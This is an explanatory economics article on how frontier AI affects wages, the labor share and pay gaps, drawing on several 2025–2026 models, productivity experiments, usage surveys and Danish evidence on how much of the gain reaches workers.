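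They fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan and ten European countries from the mid-1990s, and concluded that the labor share was above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

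The US estimate is hard to believe. For wages to rise 2.4 percent while the labor share falls 1 percent, output per hour has to rise about 3.4 percent with the same capital and hours. By contrast, the worked example in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows that with a fixed capital stock, AI raises output by only about 2.4 percent, while the labor share drops to about 53 percent and wages fall by roughly 10 percent.

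Part of the problem is how the estimate treats units. When the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 1, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, their formula reduces to:

> percentage wage gain from a 1 percent fall in the labor share = labor share × log(capital per hour) − 1

In an economy with a labor share of 60 percent and $200 of capital per hour of work, the formula gives 0.6 × 5.3 − 1, a gain of about 2.2 percent. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars, as 0.2, changes the logarithm to −1.6 and the result to a loss of about 2 percent, even though the economy is the same. The result depends on the units because the formula compares an amount of capital with a number of hours, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. The theorem still holds, and a falling labor share can still accompany rising wages, but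 the estimates are much weaker evidence that it will.

Autor and Kausik limit their argument to cases where new technology or more capital lowers the labor share. If the share falls because firms use market power or otherwise extract rents (income above what is needed to keep labor or capital in its present use), Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with no offsetting gain in output. Suppose an hour of work yields $50 and a firm with little competition cuts labor's share from 60 to 58 percent. The hourly wage drops from $30 to $29 while output stays the same. Either cause could produce a lower labor share in the national accounts, so telling them apart requires evidence on profits and market power.

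### The expert part of a job

The average wage can rise while many people's pay falls. One reason is that most jobs combine tasks that require training with tasks that almost anyone could do, and the effect on pay depends on which ones AI takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson made this argument in 2025. As Korinek and colleagues describe it, automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises its pay and the expertise it requires, while automating its expert tasks lowers both.

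A bookkeeper might spend half her time typing in receipts and the other half working out why the accounts don't balance. If AI does the typing, her remaining job is to find the errors. Fewer people can do that, so it should pay more per hour, though some former bookkeepers won't be able to do it. If AI finds the errors and she only has to scan the receipts, many more people can compete for her job and its wage should fall. An exposure score could be the same in both cases. Emi Nakamura and two co-authors reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 paper, in which technology that standardizes tasks lowers wages without reducing employment.

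A tool that helps beginners work like experts raises their output, but it can also make expertise less scarce and so less well paid. This may be why productivity experiments are hard to translate into predictions about pay.

### A model in which every occupation gains

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, study how gains and losses spread between occupations. Each occupation in their model uses workers and machines, and AI makes the machines in some occupations more productive. Three numbers determine what happens to pay:

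- s measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation.
- d measures how much more of an occupation's output customers buy when it becomes cheaper.
- m measures how easily workers move between occupations. It ranges from 1, when they are stuck, to infinity, when they move freely.

In the simplest version of the model, these combine into one formula, with changes in logarithms:

> change in relative wage = [(s − d) / (s + m − 1)] × change in relative cost

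When an occupation's costs fall, its wage falls relative to others if machines replace workers easily and customers don't buy much more (s is greater than d). Its relative wage rises if demand responds more strongly. Mobility makes this change in relative wages smaller but doesn't reverse it, because workers who leave a shrinking occupation reduce competition for the jobs that remain. They also compete for jobs elsewhere, so the effects spread to occupations that AI barely affects directly.

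Carpena and Galle use s = 1.95, d = 1.34 and m = 2.9 as an illustration, which makes the fraction 0.61/3.85, or 0.16. If AI makes clerical work 10 percent cheaper relative to other work, clerks' pay falls by about 1.7 percent relative to other pay. If clerks can't change occupation at all (m = 1), their relative pay falls by about 3 percent. If instead machines replaced them less easily (s = 1), their relative pay would rise by about 1 percent.

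Workers whose wages fall relative to others' can still gain in real terms, because cheaper output raises what everyone's wage can buy. But in the simulations, when machines become 10 percent more productive in an occupation with a tenth of all employment, real wages there fall if s is about 2 or higher, or if workers can barely move. If the occupation instead accounts for a third of spending, the overall gain is bigger, and real wages there fall only if s is high and the productivity gain is small. A technology that affects only a few jobs can therefore be worse for the people in those jobs than one that affects many.

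In the model, the labor share can also fall for a more benign reason. Strong demand for an occupation's output can push up its wage, and the higher wage leads employers to use more machines. Labor's share of costs then falls because workers have become more expensive.

Carpena and Galle apply a fuller version of the model to language models and find that real wages rise in every occupation and total real income rises by 8.7 percent. About half of that increase comes from longer hours and more people having jobs, so hourly pay rises by much less. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that people who did not finish high school gain most, at about 9.3 percent. Scientific technicians and administrative workers, including clerks, gain least. Scientific technicians' share of employment falls by about 2.5 percent, while that of mechanics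 and transport workers rises by almost 1.5 percent.

These are projections, and RFBerlin acknowledges that they rest on strong assumptions. Carpena and Galle took the productivity gains from an experiment with management consultants and extended them to other occupations according to each occupation's AI exposure. The model also assumes that firms make machines out of ordinary output at a constant cost, which favors workers because capital is never scarce. This is equivalent to the bottom row of the earlier table, where none of the gain goes to a higher return on capital.

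### A model in which replaceable workers lose

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for some workers. Their model divides workers into three groups. Replaceable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. Builders, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to make AI and are also useful elsewhere. The remaining workers, such as nurses and managers, neither compete with AI nor build it.

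AI is a perfect substitute for replaceable workers in producing ordinary goods and services. As long as firms use both, they won't pay a worker more than the price of AI that does the same job:

> wage of replaceable workers = price of AI that does the same work

When the price of AI falls, this wage falls with it, even though total output grows. Builders' wages rise faster than output because AI companies and other firms compete to hire builders. The remaining workers' wages rise at the same rate as output.

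Jackson and Kanik give one example that is simple enough to solve by hand. In it, the three groups are equally large and equally important in making final goods, and only builders make AI. The table compares each outcome with its level when firms first start to use AI.

| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' wage | Builders' wage | Other workers' wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +4% | −31% | +39% | +4% |
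| Quadruples | +16% | −54% | +86% | +16% |

This competitive version has no capital owners, so all output goes to wages, and the average wage rises by the same 4 or 16 percent as output. Some workers lose only because the total is divided differently among workers. A country with these results could report higher average pay and an unchanged labor share while a third of its workers became much poorer.

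Replaceable workers' wages recover only if making AI also requires their labor, for example to test it or prepare data. Otherwise, their wages keep falling as AI improves. If their labor is required, they eventually all move into the AI industry, and their wages then grow with output. Recovery can still take a long time. When replaceable workers and builders are equally important in making AI, replaceable workers end up with half their former share of output, so output has to double before they earn what they did before AI. In the illustration, this requires AI productivity to increase sixfold after they have all moved.

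Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI. It charges more and sells less than competing companies would, so AI displaces fewer people and replaceable workers' pay falls by less. But total output is also lower, and some of it goes to the company as profit.

### What replaceable workers can do instead

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how easily workers can move to other work when AI can do their jobs. Jackson and Kanik fix each person's type, so a customer service agent can't become a nurse or an engineer. Carpena and Galle let workers change occupation, at a cost that depends on their abilities. If workers in Jackson and Kanik's model could move freely between all three types, everyone would earn the average wage, which rises with output. If workers in Carpena and Galle's model can hardly move at all,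 real wages can fall in the occupation where machines improve. Changing this assumption can therefore bring either model close to the other's conclusion.

Wages also depend on which jobs displaced workers can enter. Suppose that in the first row of the table above, replaceable workers could become nurses and managers but not builders. They would crowd into nursing and management and lower the pay there. In the model, replaceable workers, nurses and managers would all earn about 21 percent less than before AI, while builders would gain even more than they do in the table. The gain goes to whoever has something AI needs that others can't quickly supply, whether that is builders' skills or capital with a low supply elasticity.

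The other important difference is how closely AI substitutes for people. Perfect substitution ties a worker's pay directly to the price of AI, while in Carpena and Galle's model, workers remain useful alongside better machines. In the model in Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers the average wage only if its substitutability for labor exceeds a threshold that Yango places well above standard estimates. But a frontier model that can do a whole job may replace people more easily than the technologies behind those estimates did.

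Carpena and Galle estimate how easily young, middle-aged and older workers move between occupations, both within routine or nonroutine work and from one kind to the other. For older workers, the mobility estimate is 2.9 between occupations of the same kind but only 1.4 between routine and nonroutine ones, where 1 would mean they could not move. In the US survey data from 2010 to 2019 that Korinek and colleagues use, 28 percent of the jobs found by unemployed sales and office workers were outside management, professional, sales and office work. For unemployed managers and professionals, the share was 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues expect such moves to be harder for people who lose their jobs to AI, because many of them would be looking at the same time, for jobs that other industries had not yet created.

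## Who uses frontier models, and who gains most from them?

Workers benefit directly from frontier AI only if they use it, and some who use it gain little. The evidence on who benefits seems to conflict. When researchers give people the same AI tool for the same task, the weaker performers usually gain most, but population surveys find that better-paid and better-educated people use AI more.

Both findings can be true. Suppose AI raises output by 30 percent for clerks who use it and 10 percent for lawyers who use it, but only 20 percent of clerks use it, compared with 80 percent of lawyers. Average output would then rise by 6 percent across all clerks and 8 percent across all lawyers.

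> average gain = share of workers who use AI × gain per user

The average gain is then 6 percent among clerks and 8 percent among lawyers. The estimates of the gain per user come from experiments, and the counts of users come from surveys.

### Experiments within one job

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, which introduced a chat assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

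Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI assistant spread the habits of the best agents, because weaker agents began to write more like them. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. When a software outage made the assistant unavailable, agents kept some of their improvement, so they had apparently learned from using it.

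*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) had found a similar pattern soon after ChatGPT came out. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40 percent less time and wrote better texts, and the weaker writers gained most.

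In a newer experiment, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave randomly chosen service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). These agents worked faster and got better ratings. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly, so the assistant seems to have improved how agents dealt with customers more than how well they solved their problems.

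When customer service agents at Alibaba used AI, the weakest improved most, while the top fifth got worse. The top agents' ratings fell, and more of their customers came back for further help. Agents there handle several chats at once, and with AI the best ones spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research in this area, reports that some high-performing students also did worse when they relied on AI passively. The gap between workers can therefore narrow partly because the best ones get worse, which doesn't help the others.

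### Gaps between education levels

These experiments compare people who already do similar work, so they can't show much about the gap between a clerk and a lawyer. A technology can also affect gaps in education and gaps in ability differently. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers widened inequality between education levels but narrowed it between people of different cognitive ability.

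In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) directly compared more and less educated people in an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The more educated group had completed more than half. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, and had to study a short report, explain the problem and propose a solution. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Afterwards, everyone answered follow-up questions without AI.

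The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the average for less educated people who had no AI set to zero. If that group's scores follow a bell curve, a score of 0.55 would be at about its 71st percentile.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
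| Follow-up, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap on the main task, although with the margin of error, the remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3. Less educated participants kept a small part of their gain once the assistant was gone.

Based on the chat logs, much of the narrowing seems to come from copying. Among people who used the assistant, 70 percent of the less educated and 60 percent of the more educated submitted an answer copied entirely from it. People who paste in text from the same model tend to get similar grades, whatever their schooling. Among those who relied heavily on AI, people who spent little time on the task scored as well on it as people who spent longer, but about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the follow-up questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so some of that difference may reflect how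 diligent they were to begin with.

An earlier British experiment found no such narrowing between education levels. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, asked 1,041 people of working age to improve a badly written email, judge two essays about a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. ChatGPT raised grades by 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations, depending on the task. People with and without degrees gained about equally, as did professionals and other workers. The age gap grew, however. Without ChatGPT, people aged 35 or under had little or no lead over those aged 51 or older, but with it they led by 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

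The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cruces and colleagues designed their task so that education would make a difference. In the British experiment, graduates did significantly better on only one of the three tasks, so there was a smaller gap to close. Every British participant also had a ChatGPT account, at a time when only about one in six people screened did. People without degrees who had signed up that early were probably unusual. British participants also had to work out what to give ChatGPT and what to ask, whereas the assistant in Argentina came with the report loaded. Workers who use a general-purpose chatbot are often in a situation closer to the British one.

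### Skill in using AI

School grades may not predict who is good at using language models. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students in Texas, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56 percent on the final exam, and the other group scored 48 percent.

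Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers gained more from ChatGPT, but students with high grades gained no more than those with low grades. Among beginners, those without this skill gained much less than those with it. When Anand and Idan gave beginners a list of topics to study in order, their average score rose from 38 to 45 percent and the gaps between their scores shrank. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

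This evidence is fairly weak. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, and the effect of the topic list was only marginally significant. The paper describes the measure of the crucial skill as students' own assessment in one place and as inferred from their behavior in another. If the result holds up, though, AI gives some workers a new advantage, which simple guidance can partly offset.

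### Why better work doesn't show better pay

None of these experiments shows an effect on wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no wage data, and Cruces and colleagues say their estimates do not directly predict wages. In Argentina, participants with AI did much better work but on average earned no more from the experiment than those without it. For simplicity and fairness, the researchers ranked each person against others with the same education level and the same access to AI, and gave the top third the largest supermarket vouchers. An employer who divides a fixed bonus pool by rank would also pay the same average bonus with or without AI.

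When performance becomes more equal, pay can also become more equal at the expense of the better-paid worker. Suppose a new support agent earns $18 an hour and resolves 2 issues an hour, while a veteran earns $23 and resolves 2.6. With AI, both resolve 2.6. The employer could raise the new agent's pay to $23, or stop paying extra for experience and replace departing veterans with beginners at $18. The experiments don't show which of these employers will do.

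Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments also hold the task fixed, while people in different jobs do different tasks. If AI mostly helps with well-paid work, pay gaps between occupations could widen even as performance gaps within each task narrow. An experiment in which everyone works with an AI tool also can't capture an employer's decision not to hire someone. But pay gaps could narrow if AI makes expertise less scarce and more people can compete for well-paid jobs.

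### Who uses AI at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Over four survey rounds, the share by occupation ranged from 87 percent of computer and information research scientists to 5 percent of animal caretakers. They also found that clerical workers used AI much less than expected from their occupations' AI exposure scores, while chief executives used it more.

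| Occupation | Share using AI | Share expected from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 17% | 61% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures, limited technical skills and weak incentives to produce more hold clerical workers back. The low figure for customer service representatives is striking because experiments have found some of the largest gains among support agents. The survey may understate it, however, because it only counts AI use that workers are aware of, and an agent might not count an assistant built into her employer's chat software. Figures for single occupations are also imprecise, as some are based on little more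 than 20 people.

Many people also do the same task as an AI user without using AI. Once Bick and colleagues account for the task, education, age, sex and race explain very little more of the variation in who uses AI. But this doesn't rule out a sizable education gap. If 50 percent of graduates and 35 percent of an equally large group of non-graduates used AI, education would explain only about 2 percent of the variation.

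Among current users, those who had used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar circumstances, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in a job. The earlier users may have learned from experience or been keener from the start. If experience explains the difference, people who start late could catch up through practice, but early users would still be ahead at first.

AI use varies widely by income and education in national surveys. According to US Census figures summarized in *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026), 77 percent of adults in households with incomes of at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 percent in households below $25,000. The figure was 75 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and 33 percent for people who had not finished high school. A poll of American and British workers for the *Financial Times* found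 that more than 60 percent of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners.

Richer users are also more likely to say AI helps them. Among Americans who had used AI, 53 percent of those in the top income group said it made them more productive, compared with 30 percent in the bottom group. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group that had used AI suggests that roughly 41 percent of all adults in the top group and 13 percent in the bottom group would report a benefit. Adults in the top group were about three times as likely to report a benefit, but less than twice as likely to have used AI. The groups are based on household income rather than wages and include people without jobs, so they are only a rough guide to differences between workers.

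AI use is unequal even within the same job. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that women in Denmark were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have tried ChatGPT in their jobs. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) notes that Danish workers who took up ChatGPT earned more before it existed, so their higher pay is not evidence that AI raised it. Differences in use can change quickly. Bailey cites research by Google in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among British women.

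Imas and Shukla argue that experiments mostly measure what AI could do if everyone used it well. Researchers choose the task and supply the tool, which removes many of the decisions that give experienced or confident people an advantage. When Kenyan business owners could ask an AI adviser whatever they liked, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost.

### What 81,000 Claude users reported

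One large survey seems to contradict the income pattern. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that users of its Claude models in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations described the largest productivity gains. They most often said they could do new kinds of tasks. Among all respondents who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48 percent mentioned new abilities and 40 percent speed, according to The Decoder's *Claude survey*.

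But the respondents had personal Claude accounts and volunteered to answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 waiters have an account, and the five who find Claude most useful respond. Those five could report a large average gain even if the 980 waiters without an account gained nothing. This selection bias is probably strongest in low-paid occupations, where fewer people use AI.

The survey also did not measure productivity directly. Claude inferred each person's occupation and productivity gain from what they wrote, according to a summary by Giglietto. Some of the low-paid users had side businesses, so their gains may have had little to do with their main jobs. The survey is good evidence that some low-paid people get a lot out of AI, but not of how common they are.

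Most respondents who named a beneficiary of their productivity gains named themselves. The website Rocking Robots reports that 80 percent of senior professionals did so, compared with 60 percent of people early in their careers, and that 10 percent said employers or clients were demanding more work.

### Free, paid and restricted models

Most of these surveys group people who use a free chatbot with people who use the strongest available model. Free versions usually limit use of the best models, and the most expensive subscriptions allow the most use of them.

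A flat price favors people with high wages. The clerk who earns $30 an hour and saves 3 percent of her time saves 5.2 hours a month, worth $156. If she gets to keep that time, a subscription at $20 a month is worth buying, but one at $200 would cost more than she gains. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and saves the same 3 percent gains $520, so even the $200 subscription is worth it. To justify the extra $180, the better model would have to save the clerk another six hours a month, but the lawyer less than two. Subscriptions are far less affordable in poor countries. Imas and Shukla cite a calculation that ChatGPT Pro would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries, presumably for a full year's subscription.

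Employers can remove this cost by providing a tool, which can be useful even without a frontier model. The support agents who became 30 percent more productive used a system built on GPT-3, which is far behind the current frontier. Alibaba adapted its own Qwen models for customer service. For routine work, a tool with the right information in the right place may help more than a stronger general model.

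Access through an employer is uneven too. Imas and Shukla report a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. They also describe a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms. Only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firms adopted them. So even skilled workers with a paid license often don't use these tools, at least without encouragement or training.

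Some models are available only to a few organizations, and nobody else can buy access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The wait of about two months probably made little difference to an office clerk. It could have mattered more to an independent security consultant competing with people inside the selected organizations.

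The experiments on skill and education all used models well behind those of late 2026. Cruces and colleagues warn that the narrowing they found could weaken or reverse as models improve. If a stronger model can do the whole task, workers with different levels of education may produce equally good answers, but employers may no longer need them. If directing the model through long projects takes expertise, better-educated workers could gain more.

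### How quickly the frontier gets cheaper

Access to a given level of capability spreads quickly because its price falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 59 cents in two years.

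The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year for other levels of performance. Benchmarks also leave out some office work, since someone still has to supply documents and check the answers. The cost of that labor doesn't fall 13-fold just because the model gets cheaper. Subscriptions may not get cheaper either, since a company can keep charging $20 a month and offer a better model instead.

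For many tasks, an older model is enough. If last year's frontier model could draft a good letter to a customer, the clerk doesn't need this year's model to do the same. But according to Epoch AI (2026), the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on the group's capability index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a freelancer who always works with last year's best model could lose clients to someone with the newest one.

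The falling price of AI also makes it cheaper to replace workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the wage of a worker whom AI can fully replace follows the price of AI that does the same work. Suppose AI could do an hour of the clerk's work for $60. Her employer would save nothing by replacing her, since she earns $30 an hour. A year later, after a 13-fold fall in price, the same work would cost about $4.60. If AI could do only part of her job, it would be a cheap assistant while she did the rest, but if it could do the whole job, her employer could replace her for much less than her wage.

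## When an employee works faster with AI, who keeps the gain?

Most people who use AI at work are employees, so working faster earns them nothing extra unless their employer agrees to pay more. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and saves 3 percent of her time adds about 90 cents to the value of each hour she works. Whether her pay rises depends largely on what she could do if her employer kept the whole gain.

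### Why an employer can keep the gain

If employers competed hard for clerks, a rival could offer her $30.50 and still profit, and the bidding would continue until she earned $30.90. But this only works if she would be just as fast at the rival. In 1964, the economist Gary Becker distinguished between general skills, which many employers can use, and specific skills, which are useful to only one. Knowing how to catch a chatbot's mistakes is a general skill. If the clerk is faster only because her employer built a system around its own files, she is still worth only $30 to other employers, and her employer has little reason to pay her more.

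Humlum and Vestergaard explain that in a fully competitive market, workers should therefore be paid for gains they achieve on their own but not for gains that come from their employer's investments. Real labor markets don't divide the gains this cleanly.

Employers may not know about the gain. An applicant can't easily prove in an interview that she is 3 percent faster than other clerks who use AI, and her current employer may not know either if she started using a chatbot on her own. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of their Danish study, suggest that this leaves workers poorly placed to bargain for a raise. They add that saved time may be worth little until the employer reorganizes the work so that employees have something useful to do with it.

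Many employers also have some power to set wages, because people don't quit over small differences in pay. They may like their colleagues or live nearby. Such an employer raises pay mainly to attract more staff, and often has to give everyone in the same job the same raise. Suppose the office with 34 clerks could hire one more by paying everyone an extra 30 cents an hour. The new clerk would earn $1,212 a week, but raises for the others would bring the total cost to $1,620. If AI lets the existing clerks handle the additional work, the employer saves the full $1,620 and has no reason to raise anyone's pay.

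The timing of pay reviews also affects who keeps the gain. Many employers revise pay once a year, so a clerk who becomes faster in February may wait until the following January to ask for more. By then her colleagues may have the same tool, and her speed would no longer set her apart.

### How much employers have shared in the past

Even so, employers do share some of their gains. According to NBER's *Employees See Wage Gains when Small Firms Win Patents*, similar workers earn quite different wages at different firms. That would be hard to explain if outside offers alone determined pay. When a firm passes part of its extra income on to its workers, economists call it rent-sharing.

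*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of a firm's gain goes to its workers by linking US patent applications to the tax records of firms and employees. Firms that apply for patents differ from firms that don't, so the study compared applicants whose patents were initially allowed with those whose patents were initially rejected. After winning a valuable patent, firms hired more people, and workers received about 30 cents of every dollar of additional surplus as higher earnings.

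Workers' share of the gains was roughly twice as high for those who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale, and pay for new hires didn't change. Patents that looked less valuable in advance had no detectable effect on firms. Kline and colleagues conclude that senior workers got the money because they were the most costly to replace.

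Other estimates are lower. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Swedish research by Balke and Lamadon, who found that pay changes by 0.26 percent for each 1 percent change in a worker's own productivity and by 0.1 percent for each 1 percent change in the firm's. They also cite a review by Card and colleagues, which puts the firm-level figure at 0.05 to 0.15 percent. The patent estimate is in cents per dollar, so it is not strictly comparable with these figures. Treating them loosely as shares of the $36 a week that AI saves the clerk still gives a sense of scale.

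| Where the gain comes from | Share reaching workers | Clerk's part of $36 |
|---|---|---|
| A valuable patent (Kline and colleagues) | about 30% | $10.80 |
| The worker's own productivity (Balke and Lamadon) | 26% | $9.36 |
| The firm's productivity (Balke and Lamadon) | 10% | $3.60 |
| The firm's productivity (Card and colleagues) | 5–15% | $1.80–$5.40 |

The patent figure is probably too high for an office clerk with a chatbot. A patent keeps competitors out, so the firm has extra income to share for years, whereas any competitor can buy the same chatbot. The clerk is also probably easier to replace than a senior engineer, and AI may make her even easier to replace by helping beginners catch up, as it did in customer support. If all firms adopt AI, clerks' pay could still rise, but only through firms competing for them, since no single firm would have an advantage to share.

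### What happened to pay in Denmark

The best evidence on AI and individual pay is the March 2026 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study. In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to take a survey about chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as office clerk, teacher, accountant and software developer. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers, and the researchers linked these to monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024.

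Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. To check this, the researchers offered participants entry in a lottery and randomly varied the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes persuaded more people to take part, but those people reported about the same AI use as the others.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar people in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more. But the gap existed before chatbots could have caused it, as with the old pay premium for computer users. Once Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since ChatGPT's release and allowed for earlier trends, they found no effect on earnings, hourly wages, recorded hours or the chance of having a job. They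 could rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent in either direction.

They also looked at groups in which AI might have made a difference. They detected no gain in earnings among people who used chatbots daily, people who had started using them within a year of ChatGPT's release, or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. They also detected none among workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks, or those whose employers encouraged AI use and provided both a chatbot and training.

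This is strong evidence against full pass-through, but weaker evidence against the kind of sharing that economists found before AI. Users said they saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, so full pass-through would have raised their pay by about 3 percent, which the data rule out. A pass-through of 30 percent would have raised it by only 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error of zero. If the reported time savings are right, average pass-through was probably below two thirds.

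A pay gain should be easier to detect among heavy users. Someone who saves 90 minutes of every eight-hour day saves 19 percent of her time, so even a 26 percent pass-through would raise her pay by almost 5 percent. People with large time savings showed no detectable gain in pay, which suggests that pass-through was low for them too. But estimates for smaller groups are less precise, and some people who reported saving more than an hour a day didn't use chatbots every day.

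### Why didn't users get raises?

Rigid pay scales are one possible explanation. About 96 percent of Danish teachers covered by collective agreements have centrally set pay, while software developers negotiate with their own employers. Developers also reported saving 5.6 percent of their time, compared with 0.7 percent for teachers. If rigid pay were the main obstacle, developers who used AI should have gained more, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference. The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so pay rules may still play some role. But individual earnings varied a lot over the period, and most of the workers negotiated pay annually, so employers had chances to give raises.

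Employers' ignorance can't be the whole explanation either, because users whose employers encouraged chatbots, and so presumably knew about them, got no detectable gain. The results don't fit the competitive theory well, because under that theory workers who adopted AI on their own should have been paid for it.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept easier or more interesting work instead of a raise. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, in which case there was less gain to share. The study's data can't show whether employers kept the gain as profit, because the data on firms' finances end in 2022. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't reduce their total wage bills or employment relative to others, so they don't seem to have taken the gain by cutting staff.

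If employers who expect AI to replace clerks bargained harder with every clerk, comparing users with non-users would miss the effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-users must be small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not changed their earnings. But a worker may not know that AI made her raise smaller. Comparisons of whole occupations are better at detecting such an effect.

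### The 3 to 7 percent estimate

People often cite the Danish study for the claim that only 3 to 7 percent of AI's productivity gains reach workers' pay. That estimate comes from the 2025 version and relies on workers' own reports, not pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers how much time chatbots saved them and how much, if at all, chatbots had changed their earnings, then compared the answers. People who reported saving 10 percentage points more of their time reported earning only 0.3 to 0.7 percent more because of AI. The higher figure is for workplaces that encouraged chatbots. At these rates, the clerk would get 3 to 6 cents of her 90-cent gain.

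The estimate is fragile. Random errors in workers' guesses about their time savings make the link between time and pay look weaker than it is. Humlum and Vestergaard warned that they could not confirm the exact rates with the pay records, and the 2026 version omits the rates but keeps the survey answers behind them. Among chatbot users, 97.7 percent said AI had not affected their earnings, and the average perceived gain was no more than about 0.5 percent in any occupation, even with an employer's encouragement. Pass-through was therefore probably low in the first two years, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to call it 3 or 7 percent.

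The newer version replaces another often-quoted result. The 2025 version followed pay through June 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The newer version, with six more months of data and a revised method, rules out only average effects larger than 2 percent.

### How employers affect the size of the gain

Employers also influence how much gain there is to share. Among Danish workers, 41 percent had used a chatbot for work when their employer offered no support, compared with 93 percent when it offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet of the three measures used alone, it was associated with the highest share, 76 percent, compared with 69 percent for training and 57 percent for a company chatbot.

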